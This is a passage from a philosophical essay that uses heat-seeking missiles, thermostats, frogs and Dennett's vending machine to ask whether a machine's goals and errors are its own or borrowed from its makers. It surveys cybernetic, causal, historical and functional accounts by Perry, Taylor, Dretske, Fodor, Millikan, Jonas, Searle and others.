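| An aircraft | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| An enemy aircraft | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| An aircraft's destruction | yes | no | yes | no | no |

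A missile that chases the flare has made a mistake if its goal is an aircraft, but has succeeded if its goal is heat. Rosenblueth and colleagues give no rule for choosing between such descriptions, and their own examples use both kinds. They call the torpedo "target-seeking", which describes its goal as what the navy wants to hit, but they give their imaginary light-chasing machine a "luminous goal", which is something the machine can sense.

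### Looking for the answer in the missile

An observer could try more combinations of heat and aircraft. The missile ignores a cold glider but pursues a flare with no aircraft nearby, which suggests that its goal is heat. Someone who thinks the goal is an aircraft can reply that the missile is easy to fool, just as a hawk that dives at a falconer's lure is still hunting prey.

The hawk, however, may let go of the lure if it finds no meat, and after enough disappointments it may stop diving at lures. An engineer could test the missile for something similar by replacing its warhead with a block of concrete and watching what it does after flying through a flare. If the missile has enough speed left, it will turn back toward the same flare, and its later behaviour will give no sign that the flare was the wrong object.

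In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry gave a general reason for doubting that such a machine acts for the sake of the result people notice. He summed up automatic adjustment as E + R = C, where E is the effect of the environment, R is the response and C is the constant result. A thermostat's response varies with the weather so as to produce the same temperature, but according to Perry it occurs because of the stimulus, not because of the result. For a response to occur because of its result, the result would have to determine whether the response occurs. The missile turns left when heat on its left affects the sensor, whether the turn will bring it to an aircraft or to a flare, so the prospect of hitting an aircraft makes no difference to the turn.

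Looking inside the missile does not make an aircraft a more likely goal, and it even casts doubt on "the hottest source in view". A simple sensor may respond to the average direction of all the heat it receives, weighted by brightness. Suppose that a flare is three times as bright as the engine and appears 4 degrees away from it. The average direction is then

(1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3 degrees

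from the engine, and the missile heads for a point in the sky where there is neither a flare nor an aircraft. As it gets closer, the angle between the two sources widens. The aircraft is further from the centre of the sensor's view, so it drops out first, and the missile then heads for the flare.

A sensor can distinguish flares from engines by comparing their radiation at two wavelengths. An ideal hot body shines most strongly at a wavelength, in micrometres, of about 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvins. This is 3.2 micrometres for engine parts at 900 K and 1.4 micrometres for a flare at 2,000 K. A missile that ignores sources with too much short-wavelength radiation will pass the flare and follow the aircraft.

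Better sensors reduce the number of things other than aircraft that a missile will chase, but they do not show that its goal was ever to hit an aircraft. Flare makers can respond with a flare whose radiation resembles an engine's, and the missile will chase that. The engineers improved the sensor because they regarded chasing flares as a fault, which is good evidence about what the engineers wanted but not about the missile's own goal.

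Further tests seem to move the goal closer and closer to the missile. The flare shows that the missile follows heat rather than aircraft. A mirror that reflects the engine's radiation would show that the missile follows the direction from which radiation arrives, even if nothing hot is there. A technician who feeds a false signal into the steering would show that the missile responds to the signal, whatever radiation arrives. This agrees with Powers's view that a feedback system controls what it senses. But if the goal is only a zero error signal, the missile cannot mistake something else for its goal, although it can still fail to achieve it, for example by running out of fuel.

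The same problem arises if someone leaves a lit candle under a thermostat. The candle keeps the furnace off while the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat has made a mistake if its goal is a warm room, but not if its goal is a warm sensor. An engineer could add a second sensor across the room and make the thermostat ignore any reading much warmer than the other, but a candle under each sensor would still keep the furnace off.

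"It goes toward heat" is the best of these descriptions for predicting the missile's next movement, and a pilot who releases a flare relies on it. An air force assessing its missiles will care whether they hit aircraft. The missile's behaviour and mechanism support the pilot's description, so if chasing a flare is a mistake, something other than behaviour and mechanism must make it one.

### Searching for what is not there

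The 1943 definition of purpose defines a goal as a correlation with "another object or event". It is therefore harder to apply to goals that do not exist than to the flare, which is a real object.

The definition can allow for a machine that fails to reach its goal, provided the goal exists. When the light-chasing machine swings too widely and misses, Rosenblueth and colleagues still describe the light as its goal. But they also write that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time", and a goal that does not exist cannot send signals. Their example of a bloodhound following a trail suggests how a search could begin without them. The scent comes from the trail, so the dog can follow it even if the person who left it has since got into a car or died.

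Nahas reports that Perry considered the problem in 1918, using the example of someone searching for a pin. The person "is not hunting for any particular pin" and can keep searching even if there is no pin nearby, so she is not responding to any pin.

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty of the missing goal against the cybernetic account. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. It would be strange to say that the cat has no purpose, because it might behave in exactly the same way if a mouse were inside. The hole is a poor candidate for the goal, because the cat has already reached it and is still waiting. Edwin Holt had earlier suggested that complex behaviour relates to "a larger and more comprehensive situation" instead of a single object. That is more plausible, since the cat does respond to the hole, the smell and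 the quiet. However, those features could be the same whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a rat, so they do not determine what it is waiting for.

Scheffler also raised the difficulty of multiple goals. Behaviour that would lead to one result would usually lead to others, and an observer needs a reason to call one of them the goal. If the cat's owner often brings cream to the mousehole, waiting there is a good way to get either a mouse or cream. Likewise, the missile that hits the bomber also reaches the bomber's engines and the sky above a certain village. The missile would follow the bomber away from the village, so the village is not its goal, much as the torpedo's turns ruled out the seabed. But if two results always occur together, tests cannot show which one is the goal.

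The explosion is the most striking event in the flight, but that is not enough to make it the goal. Perry argues this with a simpler example. A moving body that slows to a stop passes through many speeds, and rest stands out because it is so unlike motion. But the body no more slows down for the sake of rest than for any of the speeds it passes through.

### What would end the search

Perry's own solution to the problem of the pin was to treat the goal as hypothetical. Nahas quotes his comparison with a lock that nobody has made a key for. We can still say what shape of key would fit. In the same way, the pin is whatever would complete the search if it were there.

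*Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a philosophy dissertation, attributes a more exact version to the psychologist Edward Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper. On their view, an agent acts with purpose G if and only if it "persists until" G and is "docile" with respect to G. An agent persists until G if it keeps varying its responses when earlier ones have not led to G. Tolman used "docility" to mean a readiness to learn, so that an animal that has reached G by one route will tend to take that route sooner next time.

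This solves the problem of absence, because it can be true that someone would stop searching if she found a pin even when there is no pin. An observer can also test it by leaving pins, needles and paper clips in the searcher's way and seeing which ends the search. The missile meets only part of the definition. It varies its course until it reaches a source of heat, but it is not docile, because it learns nothing that would help on another flight.

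There are three difficulties with this solution. First, things other than the goal can end a search. A telephone call or a sleeping pill would stop the person looking for the pin. Docility helps here, since someone who had once fallen asleep while looking for a pin would not take a sleeping pill the next time she needed a pin. Second, a convincing plastic pin might end the search as quickly as a real one, which is the same problem as the flare. The searcher will usually find out when the plastic bends and start looking again, but if she never finds out, the search has ended without achieving its goal. Third, some goals are impossible. A person can look for the largest prime number, but there isn't one, so nothing she could find would be the object of her search. Her search would end when she came to believe that she had found the number, or that she never would.

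Perry tried to explain what makes a result a success by appealing to a "higher propensity", which accounts for an animal's repeated attempts and "defines what shall constitute success". This is the right kind of thing to look for, since it would distinguish a real pin from a plastic one. But Nahas objects that it was never clear what a propensity is, and that Perry described it using richer ideas such as trying and impulse. Perry had also given up the idea that an observer can find the goal in the surroundings, because the observer now has to infer it from behaviour. Tolman accepted a similar point about his own work but argued that an inference from behaviour could still be objective. He seems right, since physicians infer infections from fevers. However, the flare is still a problem, because the missile's behaviour fits more than one inference.

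### Taylor's account: desire and belief

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener had criticised Richard Taylor for not explaining what he meant by purpose. In his 1950 rejoinder, he said that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some result, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and behaves that way because of the desire and the belief.

The account easily handles goals whose objects are absent. Someone can want a pin and believe that there may be one in the drawer, although the drawer is empty. She can even want to find the largest prime number if she does not know that there isn't one. The account also explains mistakes. A fighter pilot who shoots at a flare has made a mistake if he wants to hit an aircraft and believes that the flare is one, but has succeeded if he wants to practise hitting flares. His movements might be the same in both cases.

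Taylor's account allows two descriptions of the missile. The missile might desire to hit an aircraft and believe that one is ahead, or it might desire to reach heat and believe that heat is ahead. On either description, it would chase the flare. The account explains what the difference between the descriptions would be but gives no reason to accept either. A natural conclusion is that the missile has no desires or beliefs, and therefore no purpose.

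That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Taylor used "belief" broadly. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. In the same sense, one might say that a missile that flies into a flare believed there was an aircraft ahead. Taylor wanted to use "desire" just as broadly.

The missile still differs from the man. His belief about the chair could have affected what he did in many ways. If he had wanted to reach a high shelf, he might have stood on the chair, and if he had wanted to hold a door open, he might have wedged the chair against it. The state of the missile's sensor only moves the fins, and no other desire could combine with it to produce a different action. This is a good reason not to call the state a belief, but the difference is one of degree. An engineer could connect the same sensor to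 a camera, an alarm and a device for steering away from heat, and let the missile's other states determine which it uses.

Bennett, a philosopher who worked on the minds of animals, explains belief and purpose in the opposite order. He places the theory of belief and desire within a broader theory of goals, because beliefs and desires have to "tail off" from humans and apes to simpler animals that have only weaker versions of them. His theory of goals uses the term "instrumental property", which he found in Charles Taylor. Roughly, something has an instrumental property when it is in a position where doing one thing would bring about another. The missile has one when turning left would bring it to a source of heat.

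Bennett's order seems better suited to simple cases, since a woodpecker can hunt for grubs without having beliefs as rich as a person's. A heat-seeking missile does not turn left when that would let it reach a cold glider, but it does when that would let it reach a flare. It therefore responds to being in a position to reach heat, not an aircraft. On Bennett's approach, the missile has a goal, but chasing the flare counts as a success.

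### The same object under two descriptions

Taylor's account also explains why a true statement about someone's purpose can become false when one description of an object is replaced with another. Suppose a pilot is trying to shoot down the leading aircraft in a formation, unaware that his brother is flying it. If he shot down the leading aircraft, then he shot down his brother's aircraft, because they are the same aircraft. But his trying to shoot down the leading aircraft does not imply that he was trying to shoot down his brother's. He wanted to shoot it down as the leader, and he had no belief that connected it with his brother.

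Philosophers call such statements intensional (with an "s"). They are a common sign of intentionality (with a "t"), because a mental state represents its object in a particular way and leaves out other facts about it.

The 1943 definition lacks this feature. If the torpedo reaches a correlation with a ship, and the ship is the oldest in the fleet, then it reaches a correlation with the oldest ship in the fleet. The definition therefore cannot distinguish "hitting an aircraft" from "hitting a source of heat" on any flight where the aircraft is the source of heat.

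The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that even measuring instruments have limited intentionality. Suppose that today the only hot objects above an airfield happen to be enemy bombers. The missile's sensor carries the information that something hot is ahead, but not that an enemy bomber is ahead, because a friendly bomber would have affected it in the same way.

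Information about a fact includes whatever follows from that fact by a law of nature. An ideal hot body at 900 K radiates most strongly at 3.2 micrometres, so anything that carries the information that such a body is at 900 K also carries the information that its radiation peaks there. But a person can believe that the body is at 900 K and have no opinion about its radiation. Dretske therefore thought that beliefs have a higher grade of intentionality than information does. Information is enough to rule out "enemy bomber" as what the missile's behaviour is directed at, but ruling it out makes it harder to explain how the missile could be wrong about a flare.

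### How a signal can be wrong

Dretske uses "indicate" in the sense in which smoke indicates fire and the rings of a tree indicate its age. In this sense, nothing can indicate what is not so. If there is no fire, the smoke does not indicate one, even if somebody thinks it does. So when a flare sets off the missile's sensor, the sensor correctly indicates heat rather than falsely indicating an aircraft.

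Dretske's example in *Misrepresentation* (1986) is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these align the bacterium with the Earth's magnetic field, and it swims toward magnetic north, which takes it down and away from surface water, where oxygen would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up into that water and die. One can say that its magnets misrepresented the direction of safe water, or equally that they correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field and the bacterium was unlucky.

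The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Let S be the sensor state that makes the missile steer straight ahead. Both aircraft and flares cause S. If S means whatever causes it, then S means "aircraft or flare", and following a flare is no longer a mistake. The sun, bonfires and burning oil wells can also cause S, so they would be part of its meaning too, and S could never be wrong. A theory that defines meaning by causes therefore needs a reason to count some causes and not others.

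Fodor himself proposed that false causes depend on true ones. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may think "horse". According to Fodor, this thought is about horses because cows would not cause it unless horses did, but horses would still cause it if cows never did.

The missile does not have this pattern. If new engines ran so cool that aircraft no longer caused S, flares would still cause it. If manufacturers changed the chemicals in flares so that flares no longer caused S, aircraft would still cause it. Neither cause depends on the other, and both depend on heat. Fodor's test therefore supports the same answer as the experiments with gliders and flares. Flares arguably cause S only because engineers built a sensor that responds to aircraft, but that dependence exists only because of the engineers' reasons.

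Dretske tried to explain how a representation can be wrong by appealing to function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is left. If its needle sticks at "full" as the tank empties, the gauge no longer indicates the amount of fuel, but it still has that function, so it misrepresents the tank as full. To apply this account to the missile, we need to know what would give its sensor the function of indicating aircraft rather than heat.

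One suggestion Dretske considered was to give a system several ways of detecting the same thing. A missile might detect an aircraft by its heat, its radar echo or the shape of its image. A critic can still say that the missile's state means "this heat or that echo or that image", so that the state would be correct whichever of the three caused it. Dretske thought learning could block this reply. If the system can keep learning new signs of an aircraft, no fixed list of signs will describe what its state means, and the aircraft is what the signs have in common. This is a promising answer for an animal that learns, but it doesn't help with an ordinary heat-seeking missile, which detects only heat and can't learn other signs.

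### Where the designer comes back in

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan gave a historical answer in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her view, a device's function is whatever earlier devices of its kind did that explains why more of them exist. A device can therefore have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one, because sperm exist now as a result of earlier sperm doing so.

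Millikan also looks at the part of the system that uses a signal, and asks what had to be true for that part to do its job in the cases that explain its survival. A frog's tongue fed earlier frogs only when there was food in front of it. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, the frog has made a mistake, even though its eye responded to a small dark moving object as it always does. Fodor objected that if all the small dark objects in a frog's pond had been flies, snapping at small dark objects would have fed frogs as well as snapping at flies. Selection would then give no reason to describe the target one way rather than the other. Millikan can reply that the dark objects helped frogs survive only because they were food. This seems right, but it does not settle whether to describe the target as "fly", "food" or "insect".

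For the heat-seeking missile, the argument from history runs like this:

1. The sensor responds to heat.
2. The steering uses the sensor's signal to turn the missile.
3. On some earlier flights, this brought missiles into contact with aircraft.
4. People kept the design and made more missiles because of those flights.
5. The function of the missile is therefore to hit aircraft.
6. When it hits a flare, it has failed to perform its function, so the sensor's signal was wrong.

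The first three steps concern the missile and its surroundings, and an observer could establish them by watching flights and opening the casing. The fourth step depends on the designer again. Earlier missiles also hit flares, and may have hit hillsides, and those hits are equally part of their history. The aircraft differ from the flares because somebody counted hits on aircraft as a reason to make more missiles. Suppose all the missile's test flights before the air force ordered it had been against pilotless drones. Judging by the record alone, its function would seem to be hitting drones. Its function would be to hit enemy aircraft only because the engineers and the air force used the drones to stand for them.

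An air force might develop a heat-seeking missile to hit aircraft, while a flare manufacturer independently develops an identical one to test how well its flares attract missiles. The two have the same parts and would fly the same course under the same conditions. If both chase flares, the air force's missile has made a mistake, but the manufacturer's has done what it is for. Neither a behaviouristic nor a functional study could find this difference. The difference also contradicts Rosenblueth and Wiener's demand that purpose be recognisable from the act itself. They could avoid this by saying that both missiles have the goal of reaching heat, but then neither has made a mistake.

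The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. Its makers sold it to people who wanted warm rooms, so on Millikan's view it is in error when a candle near the sensor keeps the furnace off. If somebody had designed an identical device to protect a delicate instrument next to the sensor, the same response would have been correct.

Perry thought the origin of a thermostat did not matter. He called its human design "accidental so far as these automatisms themselves are concerned" and saw no reason such a mechanism could not have arisen in nature. He was right about regulation, because a thermostat that came together by chance would keep a room just as warm. But on Millikan's view this thermostat would have no function, so nothing it did when warmed by a candle could be a mistake.

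Such a history can arise without a designer. Perry describes a bird that starts to fly south when the temperature drops in autumn, long before winter arrives. The drop is only an early part of the coming season, and an unusually cold week in August might start the flight too soon. He thought natural selection could explain such responses, because animals whose responses suited the usual course of the seasons would tend to survive. If so, one can call the August flight a mistake without mentioning anyone's intentions, because earlier birds survived by responding to cold that usually came before winter.

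Engineers could imitate this by letting a computer vary the sensor's design at random, fly thousands of missiles and copy the ones that score the most hits. No engineer would have chosen the sensor, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a hit. If the computer counted every collision with something hot, it would end up copying missiles that chase flares. To produce missiles whose function is to hit aircraft, a person would have to set it to count only hits on aircraft. Nobody had to make such a decision for the birds, because those that left at the wrong time raised fewer young.

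## Whether a machine's purpose is borrowed from its makers and users

The air force's missile and the flare manufacturer's missile had the same parts and flew the same course, but only the air force's missile made a mistake when it chased a flare. The difference lay in what people wanted each missile for. One might go further and argue that no machine has a purpose of its own:

1. What someone built a machine to do, or set it to do, fixes the machine's goal.
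2. A purpose that a person fixes in this way belongs to that person.
3. Therefore the machine has no purpose of its own.

The word "goal" in the first premise can mean what a machine is for or what its corrections tend toward. People clearly decide what a missile is for. They also cause it to follow heat by giving it a heat sensor. After that, the sensor and fins are enough to keep it following heat, even if everyone who knew why it existed had died.

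The second premise assumes that a feature that comes from outside still belongs to its source. This is true of only some features. A stone that has lain beside a fire gets its warmth from the fire, but the warmth is now the stone's and lasts for a while after the fire goes out. A banknote is worth ten pounds because people accept it, and it would become worthless if they stopped, even though the paper hadn't changed. The argument works if a machine's goal is like the banknote's value, but not if it is like the stone's warmth.

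### Who sets the reference value

The first premise seems most secure for a machine with a dial. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, describes a feedback device as one that compares what it senses with a representation of a goal state. The goal is therefore inside the device, but he adds that in thermostats, automatic pilots and target-finding projectiles it is "always set by the user of the device".

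Von Glasersfeld takes his vocabulary from the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who distinguished a purpose *for* a system from the purpose *of* a system. If someone tired of buying matches designs a cigarette lighter, lighting cigarettes is the purpose for it, and that purpose existed before the lighter did. An archaeologist who digs up a strange object and finds that it makes a flame may conclude that making a flame was the purpose of it. This purpose is part of a description of the object. Pask added that any system with a purpose for it also has a purpose *in* it. When the inventor builds the lighter, the purpose she had for it becomes the purpose in it.

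This definition makes it easy for a machine to have a purpose "in" it. A lighter has one although it corrects nothing, and so does a gun. Von Glasersfeld says that a compass has in it the purpose of indicating north "irrespective of how it manages to serve it". He requires more of living things. A prisoner planning an escape, for example, compares his present state with a picture of freedom he has put together from past experience. Von Glasersfeld quotes the philosopher Gertrudis Van de Vijver, who held that a genuinely purposive system has to construct the representation of its purpose itself.

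A machine's engineers, rather than its user, sometimes set its goal. The pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile chooses when to fire, but the engineers have already determined that it will follow heat. More importantly, a person can set a value without that value being her purpose. Suppose a householder sets her thermostat to 20 °C to be comfortable, then comes down with a fever and lies shivering in bed. Her purpose has failed, although the thermostat is holding its sensor at the temperature it tends toward. If the thermostat's goal were simply her purpose, that goal would have failed too.

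Van de Vijver's condition also needs some limit. An engineer can build a second controller that turns down the thermostat's dial when electricity is expensive. Someone still has to tell the second controller what counts as expensive, and if a third controller does that, someone has to set the third. But the prisoner did not choose to dislike confinement either, and nobody chooses to get hungry. Requiring a purposive system to construct all its reference values would exclude people, while requiring it to construct only some seems to admit the thermostat with a second controller as well as people.

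### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a different reason for denying that machines have purposes. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he argued that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose, just as a hammer serves a carpenter's. A target-seeking mechanism makes the torpedo more useful but doesn't give it a purpose of its own.

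Jonas held that animals have purposes because they have needs. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to exist at all, so it has a stake in what happens. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off. The 1943 essay had compared the torpedo with the cat because both sense something and move in response to it. Jonas thought this left out the appetite, fear and other emotions that make an animal care about what it senses and so connect its sensing with its moving.

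Jonas applied this to purpose tremor, the essay's best evidence. As Nahas explains the argument, the patient whose hand swings too widely has failed at something that matters to him, because he was moving his hand in order to drink. The light-chasing machine swings in much the same way, but it has no point of view from which anything could go wrong. Nahas develops the point using Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine. Canguilhem thought that illness exists because people feel sick, and that it is more than a departure from the average. He also thought that a sick person is already trying to adapt. The patient might learn to hold the glass with both hands or drink through a straw, whereas an overshooting servomechanism only keeps correcting its last correction.

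Jonas's case is stronger in one way than the argument from makers and users, because it does not depend on a thing's origin. A child whose genes a laboratory had designed would still have needs, and a machine would lack them even if nobody had made it. One could object that people pursue many ends that do not help them survive, such as climbing dangerous mountains. Jonas can answer that only a creature with needs could come to care about mountains.

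A need is harder to define. Suppose an electric pump with a float switch keeps a boat from sinking. If the pump stopped, the boat would sink and seawater would ruin the pump, so the pump's continued existence depends on its own correct operation. A candle flame depends on its own activity even more completely, because it exists only as long as it keeps burning. Jonas would not have said that a pump or a flame cares whether it lasts. On his view, they lack inwardness, which living things can recognise in one another because each has it. He wrote that "life can be known only by life", and Nahas reports his claim that a disembodied observer would miss the true meaning of metabolism.

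This excludes the pump but creates a serious problem. If an engineer built a robot that repaired itself and searched for fuel, neither its behaviour nor its internal organisation would show whether it had a stake in continuing, so an observer could only ask whether it seemed alive to him.

### Functions that depend on history

Other philosophers have tried to say what a thing is for without mentioning needs or inwardness. The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when

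- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A thermostat is on the wall because it keeps the room warm, and the room is warm as a result of its being there. It may also hide a stain on the wallpaper, but that is not why it is there. The same formula covers the heart, which is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes a noise. The thermostat's presence is explained by someone's choice, and the heart's by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says that Wright's article "decisively re-oriented" the debate and that much of the later literature has in effect refined its idea.

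The formula needed refining. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks gas. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of the leak, yet nobody would call this the leak's function.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a definition that excludes the leak, although she insists that her analysis does not overlap with Wright's at all. Roughly, an item has the proper function F in either of two circumstances:

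1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
2. A prior device produced it, that device had F as a proper function, and the device normally gets F done by producing items like this one.

The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, and nothing with a purpose produced it. The second condition, being produced by something with a purpose, covers cases that earlier performance cannot explain. The first heat-seeking missile had no predecessors that had hit aircraft, but it had that function because engineers built it to hit aircraft and their intentions already had that function. Millikan calls this a derived proper function.

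Her main argument for looking at history is that defective things keep their purpose. A can opener that has never opened a can, and never could, is still a can opener. Similarly, if a heat-seeking missile's sensor fails in storage, the missile would fly straight if someone fired it, much as a bullet does, but people will call it a broken heat-seeking missile and send it back to the factory. An account based on what the missile does, or would do, has difficulty explaining why, because this missile does not correct its course. Its resemblance to missiles that do is not enough, because, as Millikan points out, a piece of driftwood may resemble an oar without being one, and it is absurd to ask exactly how much a broken can opener must have in common with a working one.

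She also argues that describing a machine's dispositions requires stating the conditions under which it has them, and that the choice of conditions depends on history. A mouse runs from a cat, but not under water or without oxygen, whereas being under water is normal for a shark. This argument has less force against a behaviouristic study than the argument about defects does. An observer can state that a torpedo follows ships in seawater between 0 and 30 °C without referring to its history. History is needed only to say that a torpedo that fails at 10 °C is defective, while one that fails in a desert is not.

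If purpose depends on history, as Millikan holds, then an exact double of you formed by chance from drifting molecules would have a heart without the function of pumping blood, and when it scratched an itch, the scratching would have no purpose. Most people find this hard to believe, at least about the scratching. Millikan replies that the double is like fool's gold, which fools people who know what the word "gold" means. She wants to describe the real phenomenon behind the cases in which people use the word "purpose", as a chemist does who says that water is H₂O, rather than analyse what they mean by it. On this view, feedback is a sign that something has a purpose, but it isn't what gives it one.

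Millikan also claims that the mark is perfectly reliable in practice, because complicated feedback never occurs without the right history. This is doubtful, because some natural feedback loops have no history of copying. A star's core resists compression by burning faster. On Earth, a warmer climate makes rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the climate again. These loops may not be complicated enough to count, but then the claim depends heavily on what "complicated" means.

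If Millikan is right about function, the first premise is right about what machines are for, but her account does not support the second. Natural selection gave the heart its function, and there is no person that function could belong to. A thing can therefore get its function from elsewhere without anyone else owning it.

### Functions without history

One can also talk about functions without considering history. Nahas and Millikan both want functions to explain why something exists or why it takes part in an activity, and Ernest Nagel wanted something similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* sets out his view that "the heart has the function of pumping blood" just means that organisms with circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. Taken literally, this is false of a patient with an artificial heart.

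Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), rejected the assumption that a statement about an item's function must explain why the item is there, and complained that philosophers had never systematically defended it. On his view, a scientist explains something complicated that a system can do by the simpler things that its parts can do. For example, a heated house can stay at 20 °C because a strip can bend, a switch can open and a furnace can burn, and because these parts are connected in the right order. Each part's contribution is its function in the system.

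Cummins's analysis does not depend on who built the house, and it would still apply if the heating system had assembled itself. But this kind of function is not a purpose, and he did not intend it to be. Millikan observes that making rain is arguably the function of clouds in the water cycle, although clouds are not for anything. The function also depends on what is being explained. Someone who wants to explain why the house is so expensive to run will assign the furnace the function of using up fuel. And a part that cannot make its contribution has no function of this kind, so Cummins cannot say that a dead sensor is failing to do what it is for.

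Millikan suggests that Cummins has defined what it is to function *as* something, while she has defined what it is to *have* a function. A rock can function as a paperweight without having been made for it. This distinction seems fair. It means Cummins and Millikan disagree less than their examples make it seem, and neither has yet said whether the goal a machine corrects itself toward is the machine's own.

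### The electrician and the observer

Fred Dretske came closer to that question in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause makes a process happen now, while a structuring cause explains why the trigger sets off that process and not some other. When a room cools, the fall in temperature triggers the furnace. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why the bending of the thermostat's strip turns on the furnace instead of the garage light.

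The electrician used the strip because its bend indicates the temperature. That fact helps to explain why the thermostat works as it does, but only because she knew it, so the reason for the connection was hers. Dretske thought learning is different. Suppose a rat gets food whenever it presses a lever after a tone, and gradually learns to press when it hears the tone. A state of its brain has gained control of the paw because that state indicates the tone, and nobody had to know this for that to happen. Dretske concluded that the reason belongs to the rat.

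This defends the second premise much better than ownership by origin does. The thermostat's goal is the electrician's because her understanding determined its connections, whereas the rat's own experience determined the rat's. This defence also limits the premise, because a controller that learns by trial which of its outputs heats the room forms its connections much as the rat does. An engineer chose the temperature that counts as success for the controller, but the rat did not choose to count food as success either.

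The American philosopher John Searle thought that all functions come from observers and users. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he accepted that hearts pump blood whatever anybody thinks. But he argued that calling pumping their *function* adds that it serves something we value, such as survival. If people valued glorifying God with thumping noises above everything else, they would say that the heart's function is to thump.

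Searle's view fits machines well, since what a screwdriver is for depends on people. It fits hearts less well, since Wright and Millikan can point out that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, which would remain true even in a society that valued hearts for their thumping. Searle's claim also doesn't cover everything that interested Rosenblueth and colleagues. Whether a room's warmth is good depends on somebody's values, but the furnace burns more fuel when a window opens even if nobody values the result.

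### The vending machine in Panama

Dretske and Searle both held that machines get their intentionality from people, while people have it originally. Daniel Dennett rejected this contrast. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he described a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and the machine delivers a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also produces Q, but this is an error.

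Now someone ships the machine to Panama, where its new owners want it to accept quarter-balboas, which it cannot distinguish from American quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but Q now seems to mean "quarter-balboa", and a tourist who inserts an American quarter causes an error. Dennett thought that the question of when the meaning changed, whether on the ship, at installation or at the first sale, had no answer beyond the facts about what people were using the machine for.

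Most philosophers would agree with Dennett about the machine, whose state Q is like the banknote. He also claimed that people are in the same position. He imagined someone who wants to survive in a frozen capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect it. She cannot foresee what the robot will face, so it has to find energy, judge other robots and make plans on its own. According to the second premise, the robot's purposes are still only hers. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, living bodies are also machines, which exist because they preserved genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are only derived, ours are too.

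A serious objection to the last step is that the owner of the capsule has purposes she can pass on to the robot, but natural selection has none to pass on. Nahas makes this point against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who had explained the goal-directedness of organisms by a genetic program that natural selection has "written". Nahas calls such a program's author "purely metaphorical".

This objection seems correct, but it helps the defender of the second premise less than one might expect. If people have purposes and natural selection does not, then purposes can come from a process that has none and still be a person's own. The defender has to say that a machine's goals are borrowed because its makers, unlike natural selection, had purposes of their own. Yet parents sometimes have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and bring her up to love farming. If they succeed, she has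 a purpose that they gave her deliberately, and it is still hers. To explain why the machine is different from the child, the defender has to point to something about the machine itself, not just its makers.

### Whether artefacts can be a model for organisms

Nahas thinks that the difference is agency, and that Mayr and the cyberneticians took the explanation in the wrong direction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

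1. An artefact has a purpose only because it contributes to the goal of some agent who makes or uses it.
2. To explain an artefact's purpose, one therefore already needs the idea of an agent with goals of its own.
3. An account that models organisms on artefacts uses artefact purpose to explain what it is to be such an agent.
4. The account is therefore circular.

Nahas takes part of this from Canguilhem, who explained historically how the mistake arose. Early machines such as pulleys needed a person to work them and were obviously extensions of the human body. Then people built automata, which stored their own energy and could run unattended, and people could forget that machines depended on them. It seemed natural only after this to explain an organ of the body by comparing it with a machine, which Canguilhem considered an organ of the human species.

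The first two steps are persuasive if "purpose" means what an artefact is for, since it would be strange to define a carpenter as something that resembles a hammer. But the comparison in the 1943 essay depends on what the torpedo does, not on what it is for. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, and that does not presuppose any agent. Similarly, a physiologist can compare the heart with a pump using only the valves and the pressure, even though people make pumps for their own purposes.

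Nahas could reply that the essay relied on its readers' knowledge of torpedoes. Someone who did not know that torpedoes are weapons might have described this one as lowering a signal in its own wiring. There is some truth in this, because behaviour does leave several descriptions open, as in the case of the missile and the flare. But a frog's behaviour also leaves several descriptions of its target open, and few people conclude that frogs have no goals. The argument proves that what machines are for cannot explain what agents are, but not that a machine could never be an agent.

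Whether a machine could be an agent depends on what agency requires. According to Nahas, an agent pursues a way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over the whole life cycle. He also draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who argued that stability is a means for an organism, not an end. An organism has to be able to stay the same or change as conditions require. In a fever, for example, the body maintains a higher temperature than usual while it fights an infection. A torpedo clearly fails this test, because it has one goal and no way of life for that goal to fit into. Dennett's robot, which has to keep itself going for four centuries in a changing world, is a much less clear case.

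### Three machines

These accounts agree about most ordinary machines, which have both a maker with a purpose and some tendency of their own. They disagree about machines that have only one of these, as in the following three cases.

- A tornado passes over a scrapyard and by sheer luck assembles a heat-seeking missile, which takes off and follows a passing aircraft.
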